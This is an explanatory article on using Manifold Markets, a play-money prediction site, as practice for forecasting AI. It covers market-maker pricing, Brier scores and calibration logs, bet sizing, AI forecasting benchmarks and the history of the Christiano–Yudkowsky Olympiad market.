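# Trading on Manifold Markets as practice for forecasting AI

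## What Manifold is and why people who forecast AI use it

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions about the future. Any user can write a question for others to bet on. The site is a prediction market, where people trade claims that pay out if some event happens, so a claim's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded it in December 2021 as Manifold Markets and later shortened the name. Users bet in mana (written Ṁ), which they can't exchange for cash.

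AI is a common subject on Manifold. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, an experiment on whether an outsider can move prices, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) assembled 817 Manifold markets and found many about AI and the speed of its development, alongside others on elections, wars and the Oscars. Part of the reason is that Manifold has more markets. On 16 August 2024, they counted well over 2,000 there, compared with 10 on PredictIt, 312 on Kalshi and 504 on Polymarket, all of which use real money. Manifold also lets users write their own questions, so someone can create a market on whether a particular laboratory will publish a particular safety test by March, which they would be unlikely to find on an exchange that picks its own questions.

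People who forecast AI use the site partly for practice. Opinions about AI tend to give a direction but no date. To bet, forecasters have to commit to a number and a deadline, and they later learn the result. They can also test their judgment. After a hundred bets, a trader can check whether the things she called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, which is some evidence about how far to trust her next 70%. Trades and comments also go on record with a username and a date, so a researcher who says he saw a breakthrough coming can point to the trade, if he made one. *Manifold Markets Review*, a commercial review by Osieczanek current to November 2026, recommends the site for similar reasons, as a training ground and a public record of one's predictions.

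### Shares, prices and the market maker

Traders on Manifold bet by buying shares. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, and a NO share pays the reverse. If YES costs Ṁ0.50 and a trader thinks the true chance is 60%, she expects to gain Ṁ0.10 on each share she buys. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects the same gain from buying NO. People read the price as a probability because it settles where buyers on both sides have, for the moment, stopped moving it. *Predicting the future with the power of the internet* contrasts Manifold with Metaculus, a forecasting site without trading. Metaculus users enter the probability they believe, while Manifold users bet that the chance is higher or lower than the current figure.

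The person who wrote the question normally also decides the answer, a step called resolution, which pays out one side. According to Manifold's FAQ, the creator may use judgement, which allows questions that no official body will ever settle. Moderators overturn a creator's decision only in exceptional circumstances.

On an ordinary exchange every buyer needs a seller. A question that interests nine people will rarely have both at the same moment, so Manifold runs a program, the market maker, that always stands ready to trade. Rasooly and Rozzi set out the simplest version of its rule. The market maker holds a reserve of *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, and the price of YES is *n*/(*n* + *y*). The fewer YES shares it has left, the dearer they get. When a trader spends *x* mana on YES:

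1. The market maker turns the *x* mana into *x* YES shares and *x* NO shares. It can do so without risk, because one share of each kind is together worth exactly Ṁ1 whatever happens. Its reserves are now *y* + *x* and *n* + *x*.
2. It hands over *q* YES shares, just enough to bring the product of the two reserves back to its old value: (*y* + *x* − *q*)(*n* + *x*) = *yn*.
3. Solving for *q* gives the number of shares the trader gets: *q* = *x*(*n* + *x* + *y*)/(*n* + *x*).

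A market on whether a laboratory will release its next model by June might have reserves of 100 YES and 100 NO, and so a price of 50%. A trader spends Ṁ20 on YES, which raises both reserves to 120. The YES reserve then has to fall to 83.3 to restore the product of the reserves to 10,000, so she receives 36.7 shares. The new price is 120/(120 + 83.3), or 59%. She paid an average of Ṁ0.545 per share, because each share cost a little more than the one before it. If the model comes out in time, she collects Ṁ36.7, a profit of Ṁ16.7; otherwise she loses her Ṁ20.

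The same bet in a market ten times the size barely registers:

| | Reserves of 100 and 100 | Reserves of 1,000 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| YES shares bought with Ṁ20 | 36.7 | 39.6 |
| Average price paid | 54.5% | 50.5% |
| Price after the bet | 59% | 51% |
| Cost of moving the price from 50% to 60% | Ṁ22.5 | Ṁ225 |

Manifold uses a more general version of this rule, called Maniswap, which holds *y*<sup>*p*</sup>*n*<sup>1−*p*</sup> constant. Choosing *p* lets a market open at a price other than 50% without wasting shares, and at *p* = 0.5 the two rules are the same. *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025) confirms that yes/no questions still used Maniswap in October 2025.

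The size of the reserves is the market's liquidity. The whole fee for creating a question goes into the reserves, and anyone can add more, though Manifold's FAQ says they should expect a loss. Past trading volume is a poor guide to liquidity. If traders have bought Ṁ100,000 of shares from one another, those shares are in their accounts, and a new bettor still needs someone to take the other side now. Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?* gives this as the reason a modest bet can sharply move the price of a very busy market.

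The other side of a bet can also be a limit order, a standing offer to trade at a stated price. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of people reaching Mars before 2030 is at most 30%, so she offers to buy NO at 30%. Anyone who then tries to buy YES above that price trades with her first, and the price stays at 30% until her mana runs out. Manifold fills each bet from such orders before using the market maker. Limit orders let a trader bet heavily in a small market without moving the price against herself. They also mean that two markets may both show 30% even though only one has a large order holding the price there.

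### Calibration and the Brier score

Profit is one result of trading, but it is hard to interpret as a measure of skill. Forecasters usually look at two other results.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if about 70% of the events she gave a 70% chance happened. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, and good calibration does not by itself show knowledge. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half of the events happen, even though her forecasts do not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

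The Brier score penalizes both faults. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to a new model coming out by June, 60% to a legislature passing an AI bill and 20% to a change in chip export rules. The model comes out, but the other two events do not happen. The squared errors are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.2² = 0.04, and their average is about 0.14. Answering 50% three times would have scored 0.25, and perfect foresight would have scored 0. Nearly all of the forecaster's error comes from the bill. Being confident and wrong raises the score much more than being cautious does. If she had given the bill 90%, its squared error would have been 0.81 instead of 0.36.

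Manifold's *Calibration* page listed a Brier score of 0.174 for the whole site in December 2025. Traders also get personal Brier scores and calibration charts, which Rasooly and Rozzi list among the things that keep people trading. One commenter on Manifold saw from his chart that his NO bets were extremely accurate but that he was too confident when he bought YES at prices between about 40% and 70%. From Metaculus he had learned only that he was overconfident by about 3%, and he did not know what to do with that.

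### Why anyone would be careful with play money

The usual argument for trusting prediction markets is that if a market were less accurate over the long run than the best available expert, anyone could get rich by betting on what the expert says. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* makes roughly this argument. The argument works only if traders want the winnings, so it is fair to ask why anyone would want mana.

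Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and whose grant programme gave Manifold some of its first money, used to be very sceptical of forecasting without cash. In his post *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022), he reported that Metaculus and Manifold had softened his view. His reasons concerned what a site rewards. A site that rewarded absolute accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth, would give large rewards for predicting that the sun will rise. Manifold rewards only relative accuracy, so a trader gains by being nearer the truth than whoever took the other side. Metaculus at that time mixed the two, and on one question about a Russian invasion of Ukraine a user stood to gain points whatever happened. Alexander imagined Susan, who researches each question for an hour and is always right, and Randy, who spends ten seconds on a gut feeling. Randy answers 360 questions in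 the time Susan answers one. If a brilliant answer earns four times as many points as a lazy one, he finishes with about 90 times her points, whereas on Manifold he would mostly lose mana to her.

So a trader's winnings can work as a reputation, one that is harder to fake than a large balance of points. Users can buy mana with real money, but this doesn't raise their rank, because Manifold ranks people by profit and not by how much they hold. One successful trader quoted by Rasooly and Rozzi called doing well on such a site "somewhat of a badge of honour" in his circles. Winnings also give traders more influence over prices. *Manifold Markets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that competent traders accumulate mana over the years until they can outweigh newcomers, so people with a track record set most prices. According to the post, this makes prices good enough for many smaller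 decisions but not for ones that affect billions of dollars.

Alexander also saw that traders have little incentive to correct a price when the market takes years to resolve. In early 2022 Manifold's traders gave a wrestler with no political experience a 9% chance of becoming president. Betting a newcomer's entire Ṁ1,000 against him would have cut that only to 2%, and would have paid Ṁ35 after two and a half years. Few traders want to lock up scarce mana for that. He proposed small interest-free loans, and Manifold now lets users claim a free loan each day worth 1–3% of their positions. The loans ease the problem but don't remove it, because they have limits and traders still have to wait just as long for the market to resolve.

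There is decent evidence that prediction markets don't need cash. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, says he disproved the need for it in an experiment more than twenty years ago, and Rasooly and Rozzi cite his 2004 conclusion that what matters is "a motivated and knowledgeable community of traders". Servan-Schreiber has made his living from prediction markets for 25 years, so he is not neutral. A less flattering explanation is that people trade for fun. Alexander wondered whether the system held together because everyone was having fun and ignoring the incentives, and *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, by a user who had bet on some 400 days in a row, values the site chiefly as an odd form of social media. Fun will get people to trade, but it may not get them to spend an evening on the resolution criteria of a question about AI chips.

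### From charity to cash and back

Manifold adopted play money because of gambling law, according to its *Community FAQ* (2022). After the Astral Codex Ten grant, it received $1.5 million from the FTX Future Fund and over $340,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both funders had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and their funding influenced what users could do with the play money. One of the most common complaints the founders heard was that nobody had a reason to care about fake money, so they created Manifold for Good, which converted every Ṁ100 a user gave up into $1 for a charity of the user's choice. Rasooly and Rozzi report that users had raised $316,000 this way by 16 May 2024.

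The donation scheme was generous but bad for Manifold's business. Manifold capped donations at $10,000 a month from January 2024, and on 23 April 2024 it announced that it would now take Ṁ1,000 to buy what Ṁ100 had bought before. Manifold's *Why pivot* gives two reasons. The company had taken in about $130,000 from selling mana and was on course to pay out more than $500,000 in donations. It also wanted to offer cash prizes, which would make all outstanding mana a debt. The company denied that the change was a devaluation, because users could still donate all their mana at the old rate for a limited time. But "devaluation" seems a fair word for what happened to mana that users kept or earned after that.

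In the week after the announcement, donations to the most popular charitable fund on the site rose more than a hundredfold in number and more than two-hundredfold in value. This is the best evidence that charity motivated users, because people who saw mana purely as a score would have had no reason to hurry to donate it.

The cash prizes arrived in September 2024 as "sweepcash", a second currency that users could redeem for dollars. It relied on a gap in American gambling law. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) explains that a company can sell points, give away sweepstakes tokens as a bonus, and let customers gamble the tokens and cash them in. Chen left the company around the time it announced the plan. Sweepcash lasted until March 2025. In a letter to investors, Stephen Grugett, the chief executive, wrote that fewer people had used it than the company hoped, that it made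 the site confusing, and that looser federal regulation now favoured established exchanges such as Kalshi. Manifold would return to play money, earn money from recruiting and sponsored tournaments for technology and finance firms, and try to become the leading platform for AI forecasting. Grugett based that last hope on the many active users who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies.

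The resulting site is small. It had over 2,000 daily active users in March 2024, and the number of daily traders fell to a record low of 886 on 14 March 2025, according to the background notes to a market on Manifold's own growth. Grugett reported that usage began to rise again once sweepcash was gone. As of late 2026, new accounts still start with about Ṁ1,000, and leaderboards and leagues still rank traders.

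It is less clear whether traders can still donate mana to charity. Osieczanek lists donations to approved charities as the only way mana leaves the site. But the April 2026 version of Manifold's FAQ lists the uses of mana as creating, subsidising and betting on markets, and has no entry on donations. In early 2026, a Manifold user included "adding a major charity program" among changes that would mark a new direction for the site. A trader who starts now can probably expect to play for reputation.

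## Turning trades into calibration practice

Manifold ranks traders by profit, but a trader who wants to know how far to trust her own probabilities needs a record of them, which Manifold doesn't keep. A trade shows only a direction and a stake. If she spends Ṁ20 on YES at 50%, she may believe the probability is 55% or 95%, and the trade would look the same. Manifold's personal calibration charts have the same limit because they use only her trades.

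A private log fills the gap. A spreadsheet will do, and the work goes in this order:

1. Choose a question with clear resolution criteria that will resolve within weeks or a few months. Skip questions whose answer is already close to certain.
2. Write down a probability and a few sentences of reasons before looking at the price. Manifold shows prices next to its questions, so it helps to have someone else, or a script, copy out the questions.
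3. Look at the price and the comments. If they contain a good argument, write down a second probability and what changed.
4. Bet if a gap remains between the price and the latest probability.
5. Log the date, the probabilities, the price and the stake.
6. After resolution, work out the Brier score of each probability and of the price.
7. Every month or two, reread the reasons behind the worst scores.

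Suppose a trader gives a 70% chance that a lab will release a model by the end of March, and the market price is 50%. If the model comes out, her Brier score is 0.09 and the price's is 0.25, so she does better by 0.16. If it doesn't, her score is 0.49 and she does worse by 0.24. Averaged over many questions, these differences estimate how much her forecasts improve on the market price.

### Why profit is a poor guide

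A trader can be badly calibrated and still make money. Suppose she says 95% whenever she feels confident, and the events happen 70% of the time. In a market at 50% with reserves of 100 shares on each side, Ṁ20 buys 36.7 YES shares, which pay Ṁ25.7 on average, a gain of about Ṁ5.7 per bet. Yet her Brier score averages 0.27, worse than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% every time. She profits because she is right that the price is too low, but she can't tell from the profit that her 95% was too high.

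Some profit has little to do with judging probabilities. A trader who sees a company's announcement a minute before everyone else does can buy at the old price. She can also use arbitrage between two markets on the same question. If they stand at 40% and 55%, she can buy YES in the first and NO in the second, paying about Ṁ0.85 for a certain Ṁ1. Or she can make a market by placing limit orders to buy YES at 45% and NO at 50%. If other traders fill both, she has paid Ṁ0.95 for a certain Ṁ1. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder of an AI forecasting company says his system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The post attributes such gains partly to speed and diligence, since an AI can search for mispriced markets and bet on hundreds of them a week.

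Copying the price, by contrast, produces a respectable Brier score but no profit. The clearest measurement comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from forecasting sites, including Manifold, and forecasters see the site's price when they answer. The score is 100 × (1 − √Brier), so perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that repeating the displayed price would score 70.93. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better. The institute's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%.

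Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, a harder standard because that price was ten days newer than the one forecasters had seen. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. Even the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had only a small advantage, with a Brier score of 0.083 against the market's 0.100 on 57 questions. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." That may well have been correct, but a learner who starts from the price will struggle to tell afterwards whether she had a view of her own.

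### Sizing the bet

The usual rule for sizing bets is the Kelly rule, which picks the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and so gives large losses heavy weight. Someone who maximised expected winnings at a fixed price would stake everything on every good bet and soon lose it all.

Suppose a trader with Ṁ100 thinks YES has a 70% chance and the price is fixed at 50%. A stake of *x* on YES wins or loses *x*, so the expected logarithm of her balance is 0.7 ln(100 + *x*) + 0.3 ln(100 − *x*), which she maximises by staking *x* = 40. In general, the fraction of the balance to stake on YES is (belief − price)/(1 − price).

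On Manifold the price rises as she buys. With reserves of 100 and 100, the market-maker formula gives her *q* = *x*(200 + *x*)/(100 + *x*) shares, so she has to maximise 0.7 ln(100 − *x* + *q*) + 0.3 ln(100 − *x*). The best stake is now about Ṁ23:

| Stake | Price after the bet | Expected gain | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ṁ10 | 55% | Ṁ3.4 | 3.0% |
| Ṁ23 | 60% | Ṁ6.2 | 4.2% |
| Ṁ40 | 66% | Ṁ8.0 | 2.3% |
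| Ṁ53 | 70% | Ṁ8.3 | −1.8% |

The last column assumes that she keeps making similar bets in markets that are always the same size relative to her balance. Buying until the price matches her belief gives the highest expected gain, but a trader who did so every time would slowly go broke.

The table also shows why nobody can tell what she believes from her trade. She thinks the probability is 70% but leaves the price at 60%. A trader with a very large balance who thinks the probability is 60% would spend Ṁ22.5 and leave the price in the same place.

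Overconfidence leads to large losses under Kelly betting, but not with small flat stakes. At a fixed price of 50%, someone who believes 95% should stake 90% of her balance. If the true frequency is 70%, her balance shrinks by about 21% per bet in the long run, while a trader who correctly believed 70% would grow hers by about 9%. A learner doesn't yet know which of these traders she is, so she would do better to stake a quarter or a half of the Kelly amount until she has some evidence in her log that her probabilities are accurate. The rule also sizes each bet separately, so ten simultaneous bets on fast AI progress can amount to one very large bet.

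### How many forecasts it takes

It takes many forecasts to measure calibration. If a forecaster has made 50 forecasts at 70% and 35 of the events happened, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 13 points. The true rate at which events she puts at 70% happen could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%.

If a trader's 70% forecasts come true only 60% of the time, she needs about 170 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the error, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At three forecasts a week, with one in five near 70%, that would take more than five years. She can speed this up by counting a 30% forecast that something will happen as a 70% forecast that it won't. But she could then miss a difference between her YES and NO forecasts, as with the Manifold user who was too confident only when buying YES.

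AI questions make the problem worse because many resolve slowly and they tend to rise or fall together. The arithmetic above is only valid for independent questions. If every pair among 50 forecasts has a correlation of just 0.1, the 50 carry about as much information as eight or nine independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 13 points to about 31.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews forecasts he made in August 2025. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. By the end of 2025 the scores were already 40% and 53%. He traces much of his error to one assumption. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he wasn't sure it would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. A log would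 list these forecasts as two separate misses, even though they came largely from the same mistake.

A trader practising on AI questions should forecast outcomes with different causes, such as court rulings, export rules, product releases and benchmark scores. She should also forecast plenty of questions unrelated to AI.

### Where to find practice questions

Getting good at predicting whether a model will come out this month may not help much with forecasting where AI will be in ten years. Short-dated Manifold questions like this are about AI, but they mostly test knowledge of company habits.

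Metaculus is better for pure calibration practice, because users enter the probability itself. The current Metaculus Cup runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, with new topical questions each week and $5,000 in prizes. Its questions cover a wide range of topics, which makes their outcomes more independent, but a question about an election in Nepal gives little practice in forecasting AI. A season has only about fifty questions, so a good finish still depends a lot on luck.

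The yearly AI Digest survey is the closest of the three to the long-run questions that interest AI forecasters. For the 2025 edition, 421 people predicted where things would stand at the end of the year, and Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened:

| Question | When the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
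| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

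Where two starting values appear, OpenAI's o3 model raised the record around the time of the survey. Respondents did well on benchmarks, apart from Cybench, and worse on real-world effects. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. Those medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are weak evidence. Most of the survey questions call for a quantity instead of a probability, so a participant can practice calibration by also writing down an 80% range for each answer and later counting how many outcomes fell inside.

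Epoch AI's treatment of the revenue miss is a good model for reviewing a log because it looks for the cause of the error as well as its direction. Most of the error lay in the growth rate. Confusion between the year's total revenue and the annualised rate was another possible cause, but of the 33 respondents who explained their answers, nine clearly used the annualised rate and only two the yearly total. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, as the real figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure still gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

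### Whether practice helps

Good evidence shows that people can learn to forecast better. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament co-led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, gave randomly selected participants less than an hour of training in probability and common biases. Their Brier scores were roughly 6–11% better than those of untrained participants. *Not So Fast* (2026), from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, cites the project's randomised trials as showing that teams consistently beat individuals. Both results concern geopolitical questions, and neither shows whether betting alone on a play-money site for months improves anyone's forecasting.

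The evidence that trading on Manifold improves calibration is thin and consists mainly of people's own accounts. In *Manifold: 495 days betting on the ideas that won't let me sleep*, a public attorney in Brazil describes his betting streak and says he couldn't tell whether he had become better calibrated or just more sceptical. Some of his markets went against him over months and "only confirmed I was wrong without teaching me where". His trade history did show him changes of mind that he would otherwise have explained away, and writing markets made him define his terms. Before he could ask whether AI would replace audiobook narrators, for example, he had to decide what would count as replacing them.

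Todd's account is more encouraging, though it comes from a forecasting panel rather than Manifold. By the end of 2025 he had corrected two mistakes, and he says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. One was the halfway assumption about the trend. The other was treating a benchmark's rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, when progress was following a logarithmic curve on which that step is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Specific lessons like these seem more likely to carry over to new AI questions than a general habit of caution.

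It is doubtful that general forecasting skill carries over to AI. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argued that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

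Subject knowledge didn't prevent experts from misjudging AI progress in mathematics either. More than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that as late as that summer, top forecasters, both human and AI, had put the chance of AI solving one in 2026 at only 5%.

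One surprise about the pace of AI can cause dozens of these misses, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than their number suggests. But Alexander says superforecasters have underestimated AI every year, which is hard to explain by a single surprise. A good record on elections and wars is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI, and success on this month's AI questions is weak evidence that someone can forecast AI in the 2030s.

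### Practising when AI can forecast too

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had made a similar claim for one system the previous November. By October the best AI scored 68.8 on the benchmark overall, against 68.9 for a typical superforecaster and 62.8 for an ordinary person, according to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

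Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human figures came from a single round in July 2024, when the forecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their answers. It also suspected that the AI systems were relying on market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) supports that suspicion for general-purpose models, finding that they added almost nothing to a liquid market's price over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, while superforecasters clearly added information. The institute had itself warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

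Metaculus has a more recent comparison with human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that its team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be significant. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still finished above every individual bot. Good Judgment says these professionals are not superforecasters in its sense, but the trend is hard to dispute. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, now thinks they are close, though he has an interest in the answer because he works with an AI forecasting company. The best AI systems seem about level with the best people on short-term questions, which would put them well ahead of most people on Manifold.

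Practising forecasting can still be worthwhile for people who would lose to AI. Astral Codex Ten advises readers not to play prediction markets against AI at all, because they will lose. That is sensible advice for someone who wants only an accurate number. The blog's author asked a commercial AI system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. He got a forecast in five minutes for $8, and a human superforecaster gave him much the same answer. Harford replies that a forecast, like an essay, is often valuable for the thinking that goes into it, and that a person who has an AI write the essay misses that thinking. He also cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

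People also have to decide when to believe the AI. The same Astral Codex Ten post describes asking two AI systems how likely a US-China treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres, would be. They answered 1% and 2.2%. The author, whose own movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty, set the forecasts aside as outside what the systems were good at. He may be right, since their record on AI progress is poor, but he admitted that he had rejected the systems' forecasts the first time they conflicted with his worldview. Someone with a few hundred logged forecasts could at least check how her past disagreements with a strong forecaster had usually turned out.

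A trader can add an AI's forecast to her log after writing down her own. Bots can react to news while she is asleep, so competition from them will probably make profit on Manifold an even worse measure of her judgment, but her Brier score doesn't depend on who trades first.

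## Stating a belief about AI as a public market

A forecaster can test her judgement in a private log without telling anyone else what she thinks. If she wants others to hold her to a belief about AI, or to bet against it, she has to turn it into a question about a specific event. "The labs are getting careless about safety" doesn't name one, so two people who disagree about it could both go on thinking they were right for years.

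### Writing the question

The writer has six things to settle. For the belief about careless labs, she might settle them like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | A named laboratory starts selling access to a new flagship model and publishes no safety report on it within seven days |
| Deadline | The release has to fall between 1 January and 30 June 2027 |
| Evidence | The laboratory's website, or an archived copy of it |
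| Judge | The creator, or a named substitute if she is away |
| Edge cases | A report without results from tests for dangerous capabilities doesn't count. If no flagship model comes out, the answer is NO |
| Creator's trading | The creator will not bet, and gives her own probability in a comment |

The edge cases take the most work. Traders on cash exchanges use the word "rulescuck" for someone who loses an otherwise correct bet because of the small print, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. The case in which no model comes out is especially awkward. A creator might like to cancel the market then, but only moderators and staff can do that (by resolving it to N/A), according to Manifold's *FAQ*. So she has to choose YES or NO, and her choice changes what the price means. If she chooses NO, a price of 15% could reflect a 50% chance of a release and a 30% chance that the laboratory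 would then skip the report. Anyone who read the 15% as the chance of a skipped report given a release would underestimate that chance by half.

Manifold lets creators bet on their own questions. This is harmless when the answer is a number on a public leaderboard, but when the answer takes judgement, a creator with a large position has a reason to resolve the question in her own favour. She can avoid this by not betting, but then she has no stake in her own claim. If she wants a stake, she can name someone else as judge.

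### What a position tells a reader

A limit order reveals little more about its owner's belief than any other trade does. In a market on whether AI would win a mathematics contest, one trader had a limit order to buy Ṁ10,000 of YES at 70%, and another had one to buy Ṁ10,000 of NO at 72%. Readers could infer that the YES buyer thought the chance was at least 70% and the NO buyer thought it was at most 72%, but both might have believed it was 71%.

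An order also doesn't show why the trader placed it. She may be making a market, hedging a bet elsewhere, or betting on how the judge will read the rules. The order doesn't show how much the stake matters to her either, since Ṁ10,000 matters much less to a top trader than to a newcomer. If she also posts a comment with her probability and reasons, readers learn most of this, and the bet is some evidence that she means what she wrote.

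### The Olympiad market

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, disagreed about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this contest, school students get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three hard problems per day. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from February 2022, lists their final probabilities for the contests up to 2025. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

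Manifold's co-founder Austin Chen turned the post into a market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. However, the two men had described different events. Christiano meant an AI built before the contest it entered. Yudkowsky had written of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which might include an AI built in December and tested on problems from July.

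The difference began to matter in January 2025, when a trader called AdamK proposed giving OpenAI's new o3-mini model the 2024 problems. He argued that a gold score should count if OpenAI could confirm that the problems weren't in the model's training data. Eric Neyman, who had bought Ṁ10,000 of NO, replied that a model built after the 2024 contest couldn't qualify. Another trader pointed out that such a model's training data might have included both the problems and the answers. Christiano then said in Manifold's comment thread that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest, and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

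This didn't settle what would happen if a company announced a gold score in December 2025. One critic noted that solutions appear online within a day of the contest, so any model released that late would have seen them. He also thought the rules favoured YES, since satisfying either Yudkowsky or Christiano was enough. He repeatedly wanted to bet but decided not to. Chen had already confirmed on Manifold that one man's word would be enough, though he would first wait for them to confer. Yudkowsky wrote only that he and Christiano would probably work it out.

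Christiano eventually posted a much longer clarification, which *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) called thorough. The AI had to solve enough of the 2025 problems, with no partial credit, in four and a half hours a day. "Built before the contest" meant that the software was written, the computers existed and someone had chosen the settings. A company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best. He would give it the benefit of the doubt if it announced a result within a week, but would grow suspicious after that. He would have said 10% instead of 8% if the AI could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. He wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, they "just weren't predicting the same event".

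Other people wrote tighter questions. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* accepted only the 2025 problems, banned internet access and required reliable publications to report the result within a month. That kept the answer out of the two men's hands. The wording made a large difference to the price:

| What had to happen | Price of YES |
|---|---|
| Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges a success | 82% in spring 2025 |
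| Reliable publications report gold on the 2025 problems by 20 August | 77% in spring 2025 |
| A model published before the contest reaches gold | 12% in July 2025 |
| One of two official AI mathematics challenges recognises a winner | 0.1% in the last recorded trades |

The 12% comes from Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, which had only nine traders. The bottom row shows a cash market on Polymarket, whose trades appear in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*. Someone who saw only the market's title and price would conclude that no AI had come close.

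The price of Chen's market swung widely. Soon after it opened, a single trader pushed it from 58% to 40%. It was around 70% in autumn 2024, after Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal level, and 85% in January 2025, after OpenAI announced o3. By July it had fallen to 45%, and traders later recalled it as 26% or about 40% just before the result. One trader explained that no company had reported scores near gold on the similar US contest, and that there had been no news of anyone trying. Some of the fall therefore reflected doubt about whether a laboratory would enter, rather than about whether AI was good enough.

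On 19 July OpenAI announced a gold-medal score, and the price jumped to 93%. Google announced the same score two days later. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that both systems earned 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold, by solving the first five problems and missing the sixth. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers. Christiano confirmed the result and the market resolved YES.

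Some stored copies of the page instead show "N/A" and the date 9 December. This appears to be the sweepcash version, which Manifold had closed to trading because the criteria weren't good enough for cash prizes. A copy from January 2025, six months before the contest, already shows the "N/A" label.

### What the result showed about the two forecasters

Christiano had calculated in advance that Yudkowsky should get one "bit" of credit if an AI won a gold medal. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so an observer who had trusted them equally could now give Yudkowsky twice the weight, and a factor of two is one bit. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84 in Christiano's favor, or about an eighth of a bit.

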